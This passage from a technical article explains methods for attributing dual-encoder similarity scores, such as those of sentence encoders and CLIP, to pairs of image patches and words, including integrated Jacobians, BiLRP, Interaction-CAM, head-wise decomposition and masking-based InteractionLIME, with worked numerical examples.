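The first two were already sentence encoders before this fine-tuning, while the other three had only been trained on language modeling. The best adjusted model, built on S-MPNet, scores within 1.7 points of its standard counterpart, which Möller and colleagues consider a small loss. But that comparison uses the cosine, while their exact attributions add up to the dot product. With the dot product, the same model scores 82.6, 5.0 points below the standard model with the cosine.

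Dividing every entry of the matrix by the product of the two shifted embeddings' lengths recovers the better score, the cosine of the shifted embeddings. These lengths are fixed for a given pair of sentences, so the divided entries add up exactly to the cosine. The same researchers later released cosine-based models with exact attributions, and they describe these models' predictive performance as on par with that of standard ones.

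Even if the adjustment had no other drawbacks, someone who wants to know why an existing search engine ranked a certain document first would get an explanation of a different, fine-tuned model.

### Leaving a sentence encoder as it is

In their 2024 paper on off-the-shelf encoders, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó skip the adjustment, apply the same formula to the unmodified model, and call the results approximate attributions. These still add up exactly, apart from integration error, but to D rather than to the model's score.

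How far apart the two are depends on the padding. If both sentences have the same padding reference r, its cosine with itself is 1, and

$$D=f(a,b)+1-f(a,r)-f(r,b)$$

D equals the score only if the two sentences' cosines with the padding add up to 1. If both cosines are 0.2, D exceeds the score by 0.6. If both are 0.5, D equals the score, although none of the three reference terms is near zero. So a matching total does not show that the padding carries no information.

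The 2024 paper reports that approximate attributions often agree with exact ones at deeper layers. Opitz and colleagues, whose primer Möller co-wrote, call the correlation between the two sufficient. This supports using approximate attributions to see which word pairs matter most, at least near the output. The support is weaker at shallow layers, and the agreement doesn't justify reading the approximate values as shares of the score. When the exact matrix comes from a fine-tuned model and the approximate one from the original, fine-tuning may also cause some of the disagreement.

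### The leftover terms in CLIP

Moeller and colleagues also leave CLIP unmodified. They assume that the black image and the padding are uninformative, and that the three scores involving them are therefore close to zero. They state that their attributions are an approximation for this reason. They give no figures for the three scores, and their package's PyPI description does not mention these scores.

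The assumption is doubtful, because CLIP's scores fall in a narrow band and good matches often score around 0.3 rather than close to 1. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A photograph scores 0.30 with its caption and 0.22 with padding, while a black image scores 0.20 with the caption and 0.19 with padding:

$$D=0.30-0.20-0.22+0.19=0.07$$

The attribution matrix would divide 0.07, less than a quarter of the score, among the patch-token pairs. The rest is a constant of 0.19, the score for a black image paired with padding, plus 0.01 from the caption alone and 0.03 from the photograph alone. These last two amounts are main effects, and no patch-token cell includes them.

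It is better to print the four scores next to the matrix, which takes almost no computation, than to multiply every entry by 0.30/0.07 (about 4.3) so that the matrix adds up to the score. Rescaling would credit pairs of patches and words with a constant that has nothing to do with them.

CLIP's training doesn't push the reference scores toward zero. The contrastive loss only compares scores within a row or column of the batch, so adding 0.2 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. CLIP also multiplies the cosines by a learned factor of up to 100 before comparing them. At a factor of 100, a cosine 0.05 higher makes the right caption about 150 times as probable as a wrong one. The model can therefore separate good matches from bad ones without using the whole cosine range from −1 to 1.

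### Cones and the modality gap

The arrangement of CLIP's embeddings also affects the reference scores. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two completely separate regions of the shared space, and called this the modality gap. Embeddings from one encoder also lie in a narrow cone, so the average cosine between two of them is well above zero.

A common measure of the gap, which *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses for embeddings of length 1, is the distance between the average image embedding μ_I and the average text embedding μ_T. Some algebra links this distance to the average score of a randomly chosen image and text:

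$$\mu_I\cdot\mu_T=\tfrac12\left(\|\mu_I\|^2+\|\mu_T\|^2-\|\mu_I-\mu_T\|^2\right)$$

The squared length of μ_I is the average cosine between two images, and that of μ_T is the average cosine between two texts. If both are 0.5, random image-text pairs score 0 on average when the gap is 1 and about 0.2 when it is 0.77.

The leftover terms are large if the two cones point in similar enough directions that even unrelated images and texts have a positive cosine. The modality gap does not make these terms large, because for cones of a given width, a wider gap lowers the average image-text score. A black image and a row of padding are unusual inputs and may score differently from the average, but this geometry gives no reason to expect their scores to be closer to zero.

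Larger models may not solve the problem either. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the gap shrinks fairly steadily as either encoder grows, except that with the two largest image encoders it rises slightly at the largest text encoders. If the cones stay equally narrow, a smaller gap means higher average scores between unrelated images and texts.

Researchers disagree about where the gap comes from. *Mind the Gap* traces it partly to initialization, since two untrained encoders already produce two different cones. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulates training without this and other suspected causes, finds that a gap remains afterward, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) examines the embeddings before CLIP rescales them to length 1. It finds that images and texts form two ellipsoids,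 each with its own center away from the origin, and attributes both the gap and the cones to these shifted ellipsoids.

It is also unclear whether the gap should be removed. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes work in which adding a term to the loss narrowed the gap and improved image classification, but *Mind the Gap* improved CLIP on several tasks by widening it.

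For attribution, the shifted centers matter more than their cause. Each embedding is the center of its region plus a deviation. If the black image and the padding lay exactly at the two centers, D would be the dot product of the two deviations. It would leave out the similarity common to all photograph-caption pairs, as well as how well this photograph suits captions in general and this caption suits photographs in general. None of that explains which parts of the photograph match which words, so a D far below the score can still be the right quantity to divide among pairs of features.

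However, a black image is unlikely to lie at the center, since it presumably resembles a photograph of a dark room more than one of a beach. If the caption in the example were "a dark street at night" and scored 0.25 with the black image instead of 0.20, D would fall from 0.07 to 0.02, even though the photograph would fit the caption just as well.

This is less of a problem for differences between captions. When two captions are compared on the same photograph, the two scores that involve padding are the same for both and cancel out. Suppose a wrong caption scores 0.21 with the photograph and 0.19 with the black image. Its D is −0.01, which is 0.08 below that of the right caption, and the scores differ by 0.09. The two matrices together therefore account for nearly all of the right caption's lead, although neither accounts for the level of its score. This makes CLIP attributions better for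 explaining the gap between two captions' scores than for explaining a single score of 0.30.

The problem is probably worse for comparisons between two images, because both embeddings come from the same cone, where cosines are high, and the black image has a cosine of exactly 1 with itself.

### Where to apply the cosine's rescaling

The cosine also affects how the total is divided among the cells. One option is to treat the rescaling to length 1 as the last step of each encoder and differentiate through it. Another is to compute the contributions to the unscaled embeddings, then divide by the embeddings' final lengths. The two methods can give the same cell different values, even with opposite signs.

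For example, suppose the text embedding is (1, 0), the unscaled image embedding is (1, 0) for the reference and (1, 1) for the photograph, and a single patch causes the whole change. Rescaling the photograph's embedding to unit length gives (0.71, 0.71), so the cosine with the text drops from 1 to 0.71. Differentiating through the rescaling gives the patch a contribution vector of (−0.29, 0.71), whose dot product with the text embedding is −0.29. Dividing by the photograph embedding's length afterward instead gives (0, 0.71), whose dot product is 0.

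The patch added nothing that opposes the text, but it turned the image embedding away from the text embedding. For the cosine, −0.29 is the right answer, and the entries add up to D only if we differentiate through the rescaling. An entry can therefore be negative merely because the patch adds content that the caption does not mention.

### The number of steps

Integration error is the easier problem, because one can measure it for every matrix. S-MPNet, the 12-layer sentence encoder, needed 50 steps at layer nine and 1,000 at layer seven. For its shallower layers, the error had not begun to converge even with 2,500 steps, the most that Möller and colleagues' implementation and hardware allowed.

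The number of layers alone does not explain this. In a RoBERTa encoder of the same depth, the errors had begun to converge at every layer by 2,500 steps, and the error at the input was 0.01 ± 0.01. Möller and colleagues conclude that the error is highly specific to the model.

Moeller and colleagues use 50 steps for CLIP, but we can't tell from the S-MPNet results whether that is enough. Only a small part of the network lies above the layer they chose, which should help. But D, the quantity being divided among the feature pairs, may be small, and then the same error is a larger share of it. An error of 0.005 is less than 1% of a sentence similarity of 0.8, but about 7% of a D of 0.07.

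Even when the error in the total is small, individual cells can have larger errors, because positive and negative errors cancel in the sum. A stricter check is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual cells change.

### What a deep layer gains and loses

Attributing to deep layers takes less computation, but by that point attention has mixed information across positions, so the vector at the dog's position may contain information about the frisbee.

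A small example shows how this can reverse a result. An encoder has two input features, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. Its first layer moves half of a₁ to the second position, so the hidden values are 1 and 2, and its second layer adds them up to an embedding of 3. With references of zero and a text embedding of 1, the attributions are:

| Layer | first position | second position | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
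| hidden | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both rows are complete and free of integration error. The first row shows which input produced the score, and the second shows where the information was located halfway through the network. A heat map drawn over the photograph suggests that the highlighted parts of the input produced the score, even if the attributions come from a hidden layer.

Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that hidden vectors are not strictly tied to the input at their position. Opitz and colleagues see an advantage in gradient-based attribution because it can be applied to earlier layers, where information from different positions is less mixed. Moeller and colleagues lose most of this advantage for CLIP because they use the second-last hidden layer. Their maps still often highlight the right object, so the vectors evidently keep much local information, but the amount may vary from patch to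 patch.

The choice of layer can also determine whether a word seems to count against a match. In one of Möller and colleagues' examples, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Its contribution to the similarity is negative at layers seven and eleven of S-MPNet, but not at the output layer. Across 1,000 test pairs, 38% of the attributions at layer eleven were negative, compared with about 5% at the output. One likely reason is that, by the output layer, the vectors of the other words already include the effect of "poorly" and only need to be averaged.

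### The class token's share

The choice of layer matters even more in CLIP's image encoder because of the class token. At the input, the class token is the same learned vector for the photograph and the black image, as it is for every image, so its contribution is exactly zero and the patches receive all of D. At the final layer, the score depends only on the class token's state, so the class token receives all of D and every patch receives zero.

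At intermediate layers, the patches get credit only for the information they pass to the class token after the chosen layer. Credit for anything the class token absorbed earlier goes to the class token itself. If it absorbed the information about a dog in layer eight, a heat map from layer eleven may show the dog only faintly.

The heat map has no place for the class token's share, and Moeller and colleagues do not explain what happens to it. A simple solution is to add a row for it to the matrix. Readers can then tell from a large value in that row that the heat map covers only a small part of D.

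The class token can also be held at its value for the photograph while the patches move from black to photograph. The patches then account for all of the resulting change in the embedding. But this answers a narrower question, because it leaves out the information already in the class token.

The text's closing marker plays the same role but has a position in the sequence, so its share can appear in its own column. If that column is large, the columns for the actual words understate what the words contributed at earlier layers.

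### Choosing a reference and a path

An attribution measures the effect of changing a feature from its reference value to its input value, so a feature with the same value in both gets zero. When attributing to pixels with a black reference image, the black pixels of a black cat therefore get zero, however much the model relies on them. A white reference lets those pixels receive attribution, but then the white pixels of a white cat get zero. This problem is weaker at a hidden layer, because each vector there also depends on the surrounding parts of the image.

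Averaging over many references, such as ordinary photographs and unrelated captions, reduces the dependence on any single one. D then measures how far the score exceeds what one would expect from the photograph's average score with other captions and the caption's average score with other photographs. The matrix remains easy to compute because each entry is a dot product, so one can average the contribution vectors on each side before multiplying them. However, the computation needed to obtain these vectors grows with the number of references.

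The path affects the attributions whenever features of the same input interact. In the earlier example of an encoder that multiplies its two image features, the straight line divides the score of 2 equally between them. If the path raises the first feature to 1 before the second starts to rise, the first receives 0, because the product stays at zero while it rises, and the second receives the full 2. Raising the second feature first gives the opposite result. The straight line treats the two features alike, which is a good reason to prefer it, but all three paths give complete attributions.

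The straight line is also more natural for images than for text. The point halfway between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph, but the point halfway between the vectors for padding and "dog" usually doesn't correspond to any word. The encoder's derivatives at such points describe its behavior on inputs it never receives. Möller and colleagues suggest using the method of Sanyal and Ren (2021), which replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to the vectors of real words.

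## Other ways of splitting the two embeddings

The integrated-Jacobian method computes a contribution vector for each patch and token. Each entry of the attribution matrix is the dot product of a patch's vector and a token's vector. Any other rule for dividing an embedding among its input features also gives contribution vectors, so it produces an attribution matrix in the same way. Several published methods amount to such a rule, and some need only one run of each encoder.

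The dot products also determine whether a matrix adds up to the score. Suppose a rule leaves a part *u* of the image embedding and a part *v* of the text embedding unassigned. The entries then add up to

$$\sum_i\sum_j p_i\cdot q_j=\big(g(a)-u\big)\cdot\big(h(b)-v\big)$$

This equals the score, g(a)·h(b), if nothing is left over on either side. For integrated Jacobians, the leftovers are the embeddings of the black image and the padding. The image and text embeddings can be split by different rules.

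### A single gradient in place of an average

With a single integration step, N = 1, integrated Jacobians use only the derivatives at the input itself. If the references are also zero, the difference between input and reference is just the input, and the contribution vectors become

$$p_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial g(a)}{\partial a_i}\qquad q_j=b_j\,\frac{\partial h(b)}{\partial b_j}$$

Moeller and colleagues call this simplification Jacobians × inputs. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues had already used the same formula as a baseline in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020). They called it Hessian × Product, because the dot product of the two derivatives is a mixed second derivative of the score, and the Hessian is the table of second derivatives. On CLIP's ViT-B/16, the simplification takes 512 backward passes per input instead of the 25,600 that 50 steps require. With forward-mode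 passes for the text, a 12-token caption takes 24 passes in all.

Setting N = 1 gives the integrated Jacobians exactly for some encoders, although Moeller and colleagues call it the "worst possible approximation" to them. Eberle and colleagues consider networks in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A network of linear layers and ReLUs has this property if it has no biases, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. The derivatives of such a network are the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input, so averaging them changes nothing.

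When an encoder has biases, multiplying each derivative by its input no longer gives contributions that add up to the score. Take an image encoder g(a) = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1), the input a = (2, 1), and a text embedding of 1, so that the score is 2. Both derivatives at the input are 1, so the contributions are 2 and 1, which add up to 3 because the rule does not account for the −1. Along the line from zero to the input, both derivatives are 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest. Integrated Jacobians average them to 2/3 and therefore assign contributions of 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to the score.

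Cosine similarity causes a worse failure. If a bias-free network ends by rescaling its embedding to length 1, making the input 10% larger doesn't change the embedding. The contribution vectors then sum to zero, and so do the entries of the attribution matrix, whatever the score is. With a single gradient, splitting the unscaled embeddings and dividing by their lengths afterward therefore works better, although integrated Jacobians need the opposite order. Layer normalization has a similar effect inside a transformer, because it also removes the scale of its input.

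### Interaction-CAM

Moeller and colleagues describe Jacobians × inputs as equivalent to Interaction-CAM, a method from Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022), in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*. The two are related, but the published formula for Interaction-CAM is different. It extends Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map by weighting the channels of a network layer by their gradients, to a pair of images:

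$$E_1=\sum_c\big[\,j_c\,g_{1,c}\big]_+A_1^c\qquad E_2=\sum_c\big[\,j_c\,g_{2,c}\big]_+A_2^c$$

Here A₁ᶜ is the map of channel c for the first image, and j_c is the product of the two images' pooled activations in that channel, so it is large only if both images activate the channel. Sammani and colleagues obtain g₁,c by taking the inner product of channel c's gradient map with the gradient map of every channel of the other image and keeping the largest value. The brackets set negative weights to zero.

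The result is one heat map per image. Each map depends on both images, but neither gives a value for a particular pair of regions, and the maps do not add up to the score. Moeller and colleagues evaluate Interaction-CAM on heat maps for single phrases of a caption, which this formula can't produce, so their results under that name are presumably for Jacobians × inputs.

Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, extended Grad-CAM in another way. Their example is a driving system that decides whether to stop because of a yield sign and a passing car. They ask how much a change in the car would change the importance of the sign, and answer with second derivatives between the two regions' vectors. Their method, Hessian-CAM, works on two regions in a single network. Carried over to a dual encoder, the simpler version that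 they found to work just as well would be

$$S_{ij}^2=\Big(p_i\cdot\sum_m\frac{\partial h(b)}{\partial b_{jm}}\Big)^2$$

where m runs over the numbers in token j's vector. The formula multiplies by the patch's own values but not by the token's, so it measures the effect of a hypothetical change in the token rather than what the token contributed. Squaring also removes the sign, which makes a mismatch between a patch and a word look the same as a match. Hessian-CAM can rank pairs, but it cannot divide a score among them.

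### Relevance propagation

In deep networks, gradients tend to be large and erratic. Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP to get around this. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a single output of a network and distributes its value backward, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Each neuron's share of the value is its relevance R. A neuron m receives relevance from each neuron n in the layer above in proportion to its contribution to n:

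$$R_m=\sum_n\frac{x_m\,\rho(w_{mn})}{\sum_{m'}x_{m'}\,\rho(w_{m'n})}\,R_n\qquad \rho(w)=w+\gamma\max(0,w)$$

Here x_m is the neuron's activation, w_mn is the weight of its connection to n, and γ is a setting that gives positive weights more influence.

Suppose a neuron has the value 1 because one input contributes 10 and another −9. With γ = 0, the inputs receive 10 and −9. Both are far larger in magnitude than the neuron's value, and such amounts can build up over many layers. With γ = 0.5, the positive contribution counts as 15, the total becomes 6, and the shares are 15/6 = 2.5 and −9/6 = −1.5, which still add up to 1.

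To split an embedding, BiLRP runs LRP once for each coordinate k and then combines the results for the two inputs:

$$A=\sum_k R^{(k)}(a)\otimes R^{(k)}(b)$$

R⁽ᵏ⁾(a) lists how much of coordinate k each image feature receives. ⊗ denotes the outer product, a table of the products of every entry in one list with every entry in the other. Adding up these tables gives the dot products of the contribution vectors, where the coordinates of p_i are the relevances of feature i. Opitz and colleagues accordingly describe both BiLRP and integrated Jacobians as products of two Jacobian-like matrices.

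Eberle and colleagues first derived BiLRP as a rule that passes relevance between pairs of neurons, one from each input. This rule would be unworkable for a large network because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. They then proved that running LRP separately on each input gives the same result. This requires one backward pass per coordinate for each input, as Jacobians × inputs does.

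They also proved that the entries add up exactly to the dot product for ReLU networks without biases, and that BiLRP with γ = 0 reduces to Hessian × Product. For such networks, integrated Jacobians with references of zero give the same matrix, so the methods differ only in the choice of γ. In networks with biases, part of the relevance usually goes to the biases instead of the input features.

When γ is above zero, the shares depend on the individual weights, so two networks that compute the same function can get different matrices. This doesn't happen with derivatives, which depend only on the function. The user must also choose a rule for each type of layer. Sammani and colleagues consider this a drawback of BiLRP, because someone must derive a new rule for each new kind of layer.

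### Tests and case studies with BiLRP

To test BiLRP against known answers, Eberle and colleagues wrote a program that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits, then trained a small network to reproduce its output. The true attributions are the matching digits. Hessian × Product largely found them but added spurious negative entries, and BiLRP with γ = 0.09 removed most of these. This advantage depends on choosing γ well, which is difficult for a real model because the true attributions are unknown.

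Their other studies used VGG-16, an image classifier, as a similarity model by taking the dot product of two images' activations. At layer 31, the last before the classification layers, a 128 × 128 pixel image has 8,192 activations, so BiLRP would need 8,192 passes per image. To save time, they randomly projected the activations to 100 dimensions. The attributions therefore explain the projected model, whose scores only approximate the original ones.

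BiLRP traced the similarity between two bird photographs partly to the eyes. In other pairs it found less reassuring matches, such as a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. The similarity between two photographs with large animals came from a small white calf at the edge of one photograph.

Using BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues found that the similarity between two faces came from a few features, such as the eyes or the nose, at layer 31 and from a wider range at layer 17. They suspected that the top layer had discarded information that face recognition needs, so they trained simple classifiers on the activations of each layer. On one dataset of 605 people, accuracy was 62% at layer 17 and 19% at layer 31. On a second face dataset, it was 92% and 75%. These accuracies are better evidence than the heat maps alone, because the classifiers did not use BiLRP.

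BiLRP also cast doubt on a measure of invariance, the average similarity of neighboring video frames divided by the average similarity of all frames. This ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31. The rise may not mean that higher layers recognize a moving athlete in different poses, because for a soccer player taking a corner kick, a sizable part of the similarity came from the corner flag, which did not move.

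The last study compared tables of numbers in astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century. Eberle and colleagues built a network that detects pairs of adjacent digits and compared it with VGG-16 on two tables with the same content. Their network matched the same digits in both tables, even when they were in different positions, while VGG-16 did not tell digit pairs apart and relied partly on the tables' borders. They argue that a single pair of tables was enough to establish which model was better. One pair is enough to reveal that a model relies on borders, but measuring how often the better model makes mistakes would take more pairs.

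### BiLRP for sentence encoders

The original rules do not cover two operations in transformers, attention and layer normalization. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, handle both by treating part of the computation as constant. In attention, they hold the attention weights fixed, so each token's new vector is a plain weighted sum of other tokens' vectors. In layer normalization, they hold the divisor fixed. Neither change affects the model's output, and together they largely restore the match between the sum of the attributions and the score, with biases accounting for the remaining difference.

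A word can influence an embedding by passing on its own content or by changing how strongly other words attend to each other. BiLRP's scores include only the first effect, because it treats the attention weights as fixed.

Vasileiou and Eberle tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer. They trained a BERT encoder to predict how many nouns two sentences have in common, so the correct matrix is nonzero only for pairs of identical nouns. The average cosine similarity between the computed and correct matrices was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for direct products of the token embeddings, and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. The direct products also matched identical words that were not nouns, which the task ignores. Even a perfect attribution method might not have reached 1, because the encoder had not learned the task perfectly. Its predictions on new sentences had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true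 counts.

They also added words to an empty sentence in order of relevance and measured how quickly its embedding approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP's order worked best for all the models and datasets they tried. Embeddings in these models have 768 coordinates, and BiLRP took about two minutes per sentence pair on a 12-gigabyte graphics processor.

Vasileiou and Eberle then used BiLRP to compare models on the 1,379 test pairs of the STS benchmark, grouping the attributions by part of speech. In BERT with averaged token vectors and no fine-tuning for similarity, the largest contribution came from matching the separator markers that end the two sentences. In Sentence-BERT, this match contributed much less, and pairs of nouns contributed most. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.473 for BERT and 0.847 for Sentence-BERT. The markers may not explain BERT's weaker result, because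 a contribution that is the same for every sentence pair would not change the ranking. Vasileiou and Eberle also add up the attributions in each group, so nouns may rank high partly because sentences contain many of them.

In a second comparison, multilingual BERT's correlations dropped from between 47.3 and 58.5 for sentence pairs in a single language to between 24.8 and 35.5 when one sentence was in English and the other in another language. The attributions show that pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs contributed less in English-German sentence pairs than in English ones, which accounts for some of the lost similarity.

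On 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, Sentence-BERT and BERT relied mostly on pairs of identical or closely related words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia". The top word pairs for SGPT, a sentence encoder based on a GPT-style model, often included the names of gene-regulating molecules. Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that SGPT is better at matching specialist vocabulary. The examples support this only weakly, since they include "miR-126" with "reports" and "regulated" with "of", which are hard to interpret as matches in meaning.

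### Splitting CLIP's image embedding by head and patch

Once the attention weights are fixed, one can also read each patch's contribution directly from CLIP's class token, without a backward pass. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, start from the fact that each layer of a Vision Transformer adds its output to the class token's vector. The final vector is therefore a sum of the token's initial value and the outputs of all attention layers and all MLPs, the small networks that follow each attention layer. An attention layer's output is in turn a sum over its heads, which run in parallel, and over the tokens they attend to. Adding up everything that comes from patch i gives

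$$p_i=\sum_{l}\sum_{h}P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

Here z is the patch's vector just before layer l, α is the class token's attention weight on that patch in head h, W is that head's linear map, and P is CLIP's final projection. The main formula leaves out layer normalization, which Gandelsman and colleagues address in an appendix.

The dot product of p_i with a text embedding is patch i's share of the score for that text. Repeating this for every patch and many texts gives a patch-by-text table from a single run of the image encoder. The text embedding is not split, so for one caption the result is a first-order map. To get a column for each word, one can instead take dot products with the words' contribution vectors from integrated Jacobians or BiLRP.

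The class token's initial value, the MLP outputs and the class token's attention to itself contribute to the image embedding but belong to no patch. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all the MLPs' direct contributions with their averages over many images, and the ImageNet classification accuracy of a ViT-B/16 model dropped from 70.22% to 67.04%. Doing the same to the attention layers before the last four also had little effect. These tests show that the replaced terms help little in telling images apart. The terms may still be large, and their averages remain in the embedding and count toward every score.

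The contributions also include only direct effects. If an early layer detects a wheel and a late layer passes this on to the class token, the late layer gets the credit. As with other attributions to hidden layers, the vector at a patch's position in the late layer may already contain information from elsewhere in the image.

This split can also show which head a contribution came from. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote TextSpan, an algorithm that labels a head with texts from a large pool. It picks the text whose direction in the embedding space accounts for the most variation in the head's output, removes that direction, and repeats. In a ViT-L model, one head's labels mostly describe colors, another's numbers of objects, and another's shapes. On a dataset of waterbirds and land birds in which the background often indicates the type of bird, removing the heads that responded to the background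 raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 48% to 73%.

The method depends on the architecture. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that it does not apply directly to Vision Transformers with other forms of attention, such as attention restricted to windows of the image. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) adapts it to the CLIP models whose image encoder is a convolutional network. These models use attention only once, to pool the image's positions into an embedding, so the contributions of all heads and positions, including the class token, add up to the whole embedding. Because these models have few heads and each head encodes several concepts, the paper further divides the heads' contributions among individual neurons.

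### Multiplying the output embeddings directly

A simpler idea is to apply CLIP's final projection to every patch's output vector and compare the result with the text embedding. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, call this an image-text similarity map. With z_i for the patch's final vector and t for the text embedding, the value at patch i is

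$$M_i=\frac{Pz_i}{\|Pz_i\|}\cdot\frac{t}{\|t\|}$$

In their version, t appears to represent a whole text. Moeller and colleagues also use the formula with each token's vector in place of t, which gives a patch-token matrix. Either version needs just one run of each encoder.

However, CLIP's Vision Transformers do not use these final patch vectors to compute the score. The formula of Gandelsman and colleagues shows that the last layer's attention uses the patch vectors from before that layer. Replacing the final vectors with any others could therefore change the map completely without changing the score. Training never corrected the final vectors, because the loss doesn't depend on them. They may still contain similar information to what the class token received, since all positions share the same layer weights, but this isn't guaranteed.

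The values do not add up to the score. Rescaling every patch vector to length 1 discards information about how strongly each patch contributed. Li and colleagues then stretch each map to run from 0 to 1, so even a text unrelated to the image gets a map with a bright spot.

Li and colleagues found that the maps consistently highlight the background instead of the object the text names. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) reports the same reversal, along with scattered noise. Li and colleagues proposed inverting the maps as one remedy, which suggests that the patch vectors contain information about where the object is, though not in a form that the formula extracts correctly.

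The unused vectors are probably only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues kept CLIP's encoders fixed and trained new projections on embeddings pooled from the patches in different ways. With average pooling, every patch vector enters the score, but the maps still favored the background. Only max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each channel, moved the highlights to the object. They conclude that average-like pooling shifts features from the object to the background. If so, even an exact split of the score among output positions can assign an object's contribution to the background.

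To avoid the unused vectors, Moeller and colleagues also applied the formula to the second-to-last hidden layer, whose patch vectors the class token can still use. But CLIP's final projection was trained on the last layer's output, so it may not work on an earlier layer.

### When the products are the score

Direct multiplication is exact for models that average their output vectors and compare the averages by a dot product. If g(a) is the mean of n vectors z_i and h(b) the mean of m vectors y_j, then

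$$g(a)\cdot h(b)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_i\sum_j z_i\cdot y_j$$

For the cosine, one also divides by the lengths of the two averages. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) uses a split of this kind to show how much each location adds to the similarity of two images. This kind of split also suits sentence encoders with average pooling, at least at the output layer. *Visualizing Paired Image Similarity in Transformer Networks* (Black, Stylianou and colleagues) develops a related method for image pairs in transformers.

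Sammani and colleagues point out that the exact split no longer holds if the model processes the averages further before comparing them. Many contrastive image models do this with a small network called a projection head. If that network is nonlinear, its output for the average is generally not the average of its outputs for the individual locations.

Late-interaction models make the products part of their design. ColBERT, a text-retrieval model from 2020, keeps one vector for every token instead of compressing each text into a single embedding. For each word or word piece in the query, it finds the most similar token in the document, then adds up these similarities:

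$$s=\sum_i\max_j\;q_i\cdot d_j$$

Computing the score therefore also produces the attribution matrix. Each query token has one nonzero entry, for its best match, and the entries add up to the score without any reference input or gradient. However, the search index must store a vector for every token of every document.

A word's value in this matrix can differ from the effect of deleting that word. If a query word has a similarity of 0.80 with one document word and 0.79 with another, the first gets 0.80 and the second gets nothing. Yet deleting the first would lower the score by only 0.01 if the other vectors stayed the same. They might change, because each token's vector contains information from the words around it.

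## Estimating interactions by masking parts of both inputs

One can hide parts of the image and the text and record how the similarity score changes. This doesn't use the encoder's derivatives, layers or output vectors, so it works even for a model that returns only scores, such as one behind a commercial interface. Nor does one have to choose a hidden layer. The class token never receives a share of the score, because it stays in place while the input changes.

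### One patch and one word

Let v(M) be the score when only the features in the set M are visible and a neutral value replaces all the others. If everything except a patch i and a token j is hidden, their interaction is

$$v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\varnothing)$$

Suppose CLIP gives a blank image and a blank text a score of 0.18. Revealing only the patch with a dog's head raises the score to 0.20, revealing only the word "dog" raises it to 0.19, and revealing both raises it to 0.26. The two features add 0.02 and 0.01 separately and 0.08 together, so their interaction is 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.05.

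Integrated Jacobians distribute the same difference, D, taken for the whole image and the whole text. Masking methods apply it to each pair directly, so they must also decide which other features are visible. If all the others are hidden, the encoders process a dog's head surrounded by gray and a one-word text. If all the others are visible, hiding the patch may change little, because its neighbors show the same dog. The interaction therefore depends on the context S, the set of other visible features:

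$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\big]-\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

With 196 patches and 30 tokens, each pair has 2²²⁴ possible contexts. Masking methods differ mainly in how they weight these contexts.

In a dual encoder, this difference is a dot product. If S consists of the patches S_a and the tokens S_b, then

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=\big[g(S_a\cup\{i\})-g(S_a)\big]\cdot\big[h(S_b\cup\{j\})-h(S_b)\big]$$

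Here g(S_a) is the embedding of the image with only the patches S_a visible, and h(S_b) is the embedding of the text with only the words S_b visible. Both are rescaled to length 1 if the score is a cosine. The first bracket is the change in the image embedding when the patch is added, and the second is the change in the text embedding when the word is added.

### InteractionLIME

Moeller and colleagues credit InteractionLIME with pioneering the attribution of interactions between captions and images in CLIP. The method comes from Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*. It extends LIME, which explains a single prediction by masking random parts of the input, recording the model's outputs, and fitting a simple model to them. This simple model is called a surrogate. In LIME it is usually linear, with one weight per feature.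 InteractionLIME uses a bilinear surrogate, with one weight per pair:

$$s\approx z_a^{\top}W z_b+c$$

The vector z_a has a 1 for each visible part of the image and a 0 for each hidden part, and z_b is defined the same way for the text. Weighted least squares finds the matrix W and the constant c that best reproduce the scores of the sampled masks, with some masks counting more than others. W is the attribution matrix.

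This surrogate has no main effects. It predicts the same score, c, whenever one of the two inputs is completely hidden, although a photograph and a black image can score differently with an empty text. The fit can therefore assign a main effect to a pair. Suppose revealing a patch always raises the score from 0 to 0.1, whether or not a certain word is visible, so the true interaction is zero. The surrogate must predict c for the three masks that hide at least one of the two features. If all four masks count equally, the best value for c is the average of those three scores, 0.033. The fit then gives the pair an interaction W of 0.067 to reach 0.1 when both features are visible.

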